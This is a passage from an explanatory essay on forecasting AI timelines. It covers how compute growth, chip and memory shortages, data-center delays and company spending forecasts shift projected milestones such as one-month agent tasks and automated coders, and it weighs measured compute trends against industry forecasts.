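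Under this theory, if compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. The researchers tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms with varying amounts of training compute. Time horizon rose with compute along nearly the same line in both families, across about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

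The analysis bases future compute on OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In that forecast, spending grows at about the past rate until 2028 and then slows. If the past trend continued, AI agents would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029, but under OpenAI's forecast they would do so in 2033. The delay for completing such tasks 80% of the time is seven years.

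So one company's spending forecast delays the projected milestone by four years. No one knows yet how accurate that forecast is. Listed companies have usually raised their first capex guidance, and OpenAI has since leased a 10 GW campus, so its forecast for the late 2020s may be out of date. But the listed companies' guidance covered only a year ahead, and a lease doesn't guarantee that a data center will be running.

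The result also depends on the model. Whitfill and colleagues found that if the gains from more compute gradually shrink, as the flattening may indicate, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. If researchers' labor also contributes to algorithms, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast.

The AI Futures Project made a similar adjustment in December 2025. Its new model put the median date for a "superhuman coder" at December 2031, five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff accounted for about one of these years. Another year came from treating compute for experiments as a limit on research, and most of the rest came from a lower estimate of how much AI already speeds up that research.

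The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August forecasts were slightly earlier still. These changes did not come from new compute forecasts. Halstead notes that the group has not updated the model's compute inputs since December 2025, and that he now expects more AI capex than he did then. Updating the inputs would probably make the dates earlier.

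### Errors that cancel

A forecaster who estimates 2026 compute from analysts' spending forecasts and developers' opening dates makes two mistakes in opposite directions. Multiplying the ratio for equipment purchases by the ratio for on-time openings gives

1.31 × 0.72 ≈ 0.94

With a seven-month doubling time, the two errors together delay the date by less than three weeks, while either error alone would move it by about three months. Correcting only one of them would make the timeline less accurate.

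How much the errors cancel depends on whether companies are short of chips or short of buildings and power. The multiplication assumes that companies that spend more also schedule more sites. If buildings and power are the limit, the extra chips wait in warehouses and the ratio is 0.72. If chips are the limit and companies can fit them into existing buildings, late sites matter little and the ratio is closer to 1.31.

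The effect on timelines also depends on whether the spending boom continues. If spending fell to 70% of the forecast and sites still opened late, the ratio would be about 0.5, and the two errors would together cause a delay of seven months.

### Errors that add up

A shortage that affects several steps at once pushes them all the same way. Memory is the clearest case because every AI chip needs it. Suppose a forecaster gets spending exactly right, but memory prices raise the cost of equipment by 12% and only 72% of sites open on time:

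(1 ÷ 1.12) × 0.72 ≈ 0.64

The shortage also slows growth. Dean assumed that memory and packaging would both expand 1.65x a year. If memory grew only 1.4x, the computing power of each year's new chips would grow about 1.9x a year instead of 2.2x, and would double every 13 months instead of every ten. Any given shortfall would then take longer to make up. A ratio of 0.64 is a delay of between six and seven months at 2.2x a year, and of more than eight months at 1.9x.

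Power has a similar effect within a region. During the Texas audit, for example, companies could not make up for a delay at one Texas site by using another.

Leading AI companies have so far gotten around such shortages by taking compute from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. When Anthropic needed more in 2026, it rented all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor for up to $15 billion a year.

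The two companies' room to make up for a shortfall by taking a larger share of supply is shrinking. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and grow a third faster than the rest of the world, which doubles their share in about two and a half years and takes it to about 80% in five. If the world's supply turned out 25% smaller than forecast, they could still get what they planned at a 20% share by raising it to 27%, but at an 80% share they would need 107%. Once their share is that large, errors in forecasts of world chip production would directly affect the timeline.

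### Industry forecasts or measured compute?

The main alternative to industry forecasts is to measure the compute already running and extend the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the leading systems' performance doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, Colossus, had 200,000 chips. Extending the nine-month trend from there gives about 930,000 H100 equivalents for late November 2026. The actual record was 1.11 million early that month and 1.475 million at the end. The trend was too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, so it reaches those levels of compute two to six months too late.

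That is a respectable result for a forecast 20 months ahead that needed no information about companies' plans. Measured trends also count only what has opened, so they already reflect the usual delays, and no developer or utility can inflate them. In the last two years, assuming capex growth would match the previous year's also beat the analysts' forecasts.

But measured compute is partly an estimate. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes simulations that produce a range for each company, because labs mostly rent their compute and rarely say how much. OpenAI's fourfold annual growth is based on three year-end figures. A site's owner may also not be its main user, as with Colossus 1, so a trend in sites does not reliably indicate how much compute one lab can train on.

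The more serious weakness is that extrapolating a trend doesn't show when it will end. If OpenAI's compute spending kept tripling every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than all the AI investment in the world in 2026. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's scaling of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would take until about 2050.

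For dates up to about 2028, measured compute is a better starting point than industry forecasts because its record is at least as good and its errors are easier to understand. Industry information still helps set an upper limit. Dean's estimate of world compute was reasonable because it started from factory capacity, which manufacturers plan a year or more ahead, rather than from announced campuses.

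Neither method's track record helps much for later dates. Extending the trend assumes that no limit will slow growth, and using a company's long-range forecast relies on one firm's guess about its own revenue. A careful forecaster would calculate the timeline with both methods. The gap between the two results, which was four years for Whitfill and colleagues, shows the uncertainty better than either date alone.

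### Forecasters who give compute less weight

Some forecasters think even exact compute forecasts would do little to reduce uncertainty about AI timelines. Lifland and Kokotajlo write that most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. In most of their group's simulations, better software contributes more than half of the progress toward AGI.

Their simplest model contains no compute at all. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a five-month doubling time for the amount above 1x, and 20x for an automated coder. The amount above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19:

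5 months × log2(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2x, the top of the range METR found in a study that it thinks was biased downward, the wait is 33 months, until about May 2029. Uncertainty about this one measurement moves the date by a year, more than losing half the expected compute would.

Compute still matters. Uplift grew this fast while leading companies were quadrupling their compute every year, and the five-month doubling assumes that whatever caused that growth will continue. The group's full model allows for slower compute growth, which is why it still needs compute inputs. Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out political delays such as the Texas audit.

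Compute would matter least if AI could improve its own algorithms quickly without more chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, while the AI Futures Project allows for it. In 38% of the project's simulations, better research judgment alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, and progress would depend more on additional compute.

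Others doubt that more compute will make models much more capable. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text for training will also run out around the end of the decade, and that current methods of training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, puts AGI about a decade away because he doubts today's model designs. If these sceptics are right, a timeline based on an accurate forecast of data center capacity could still be years too early.
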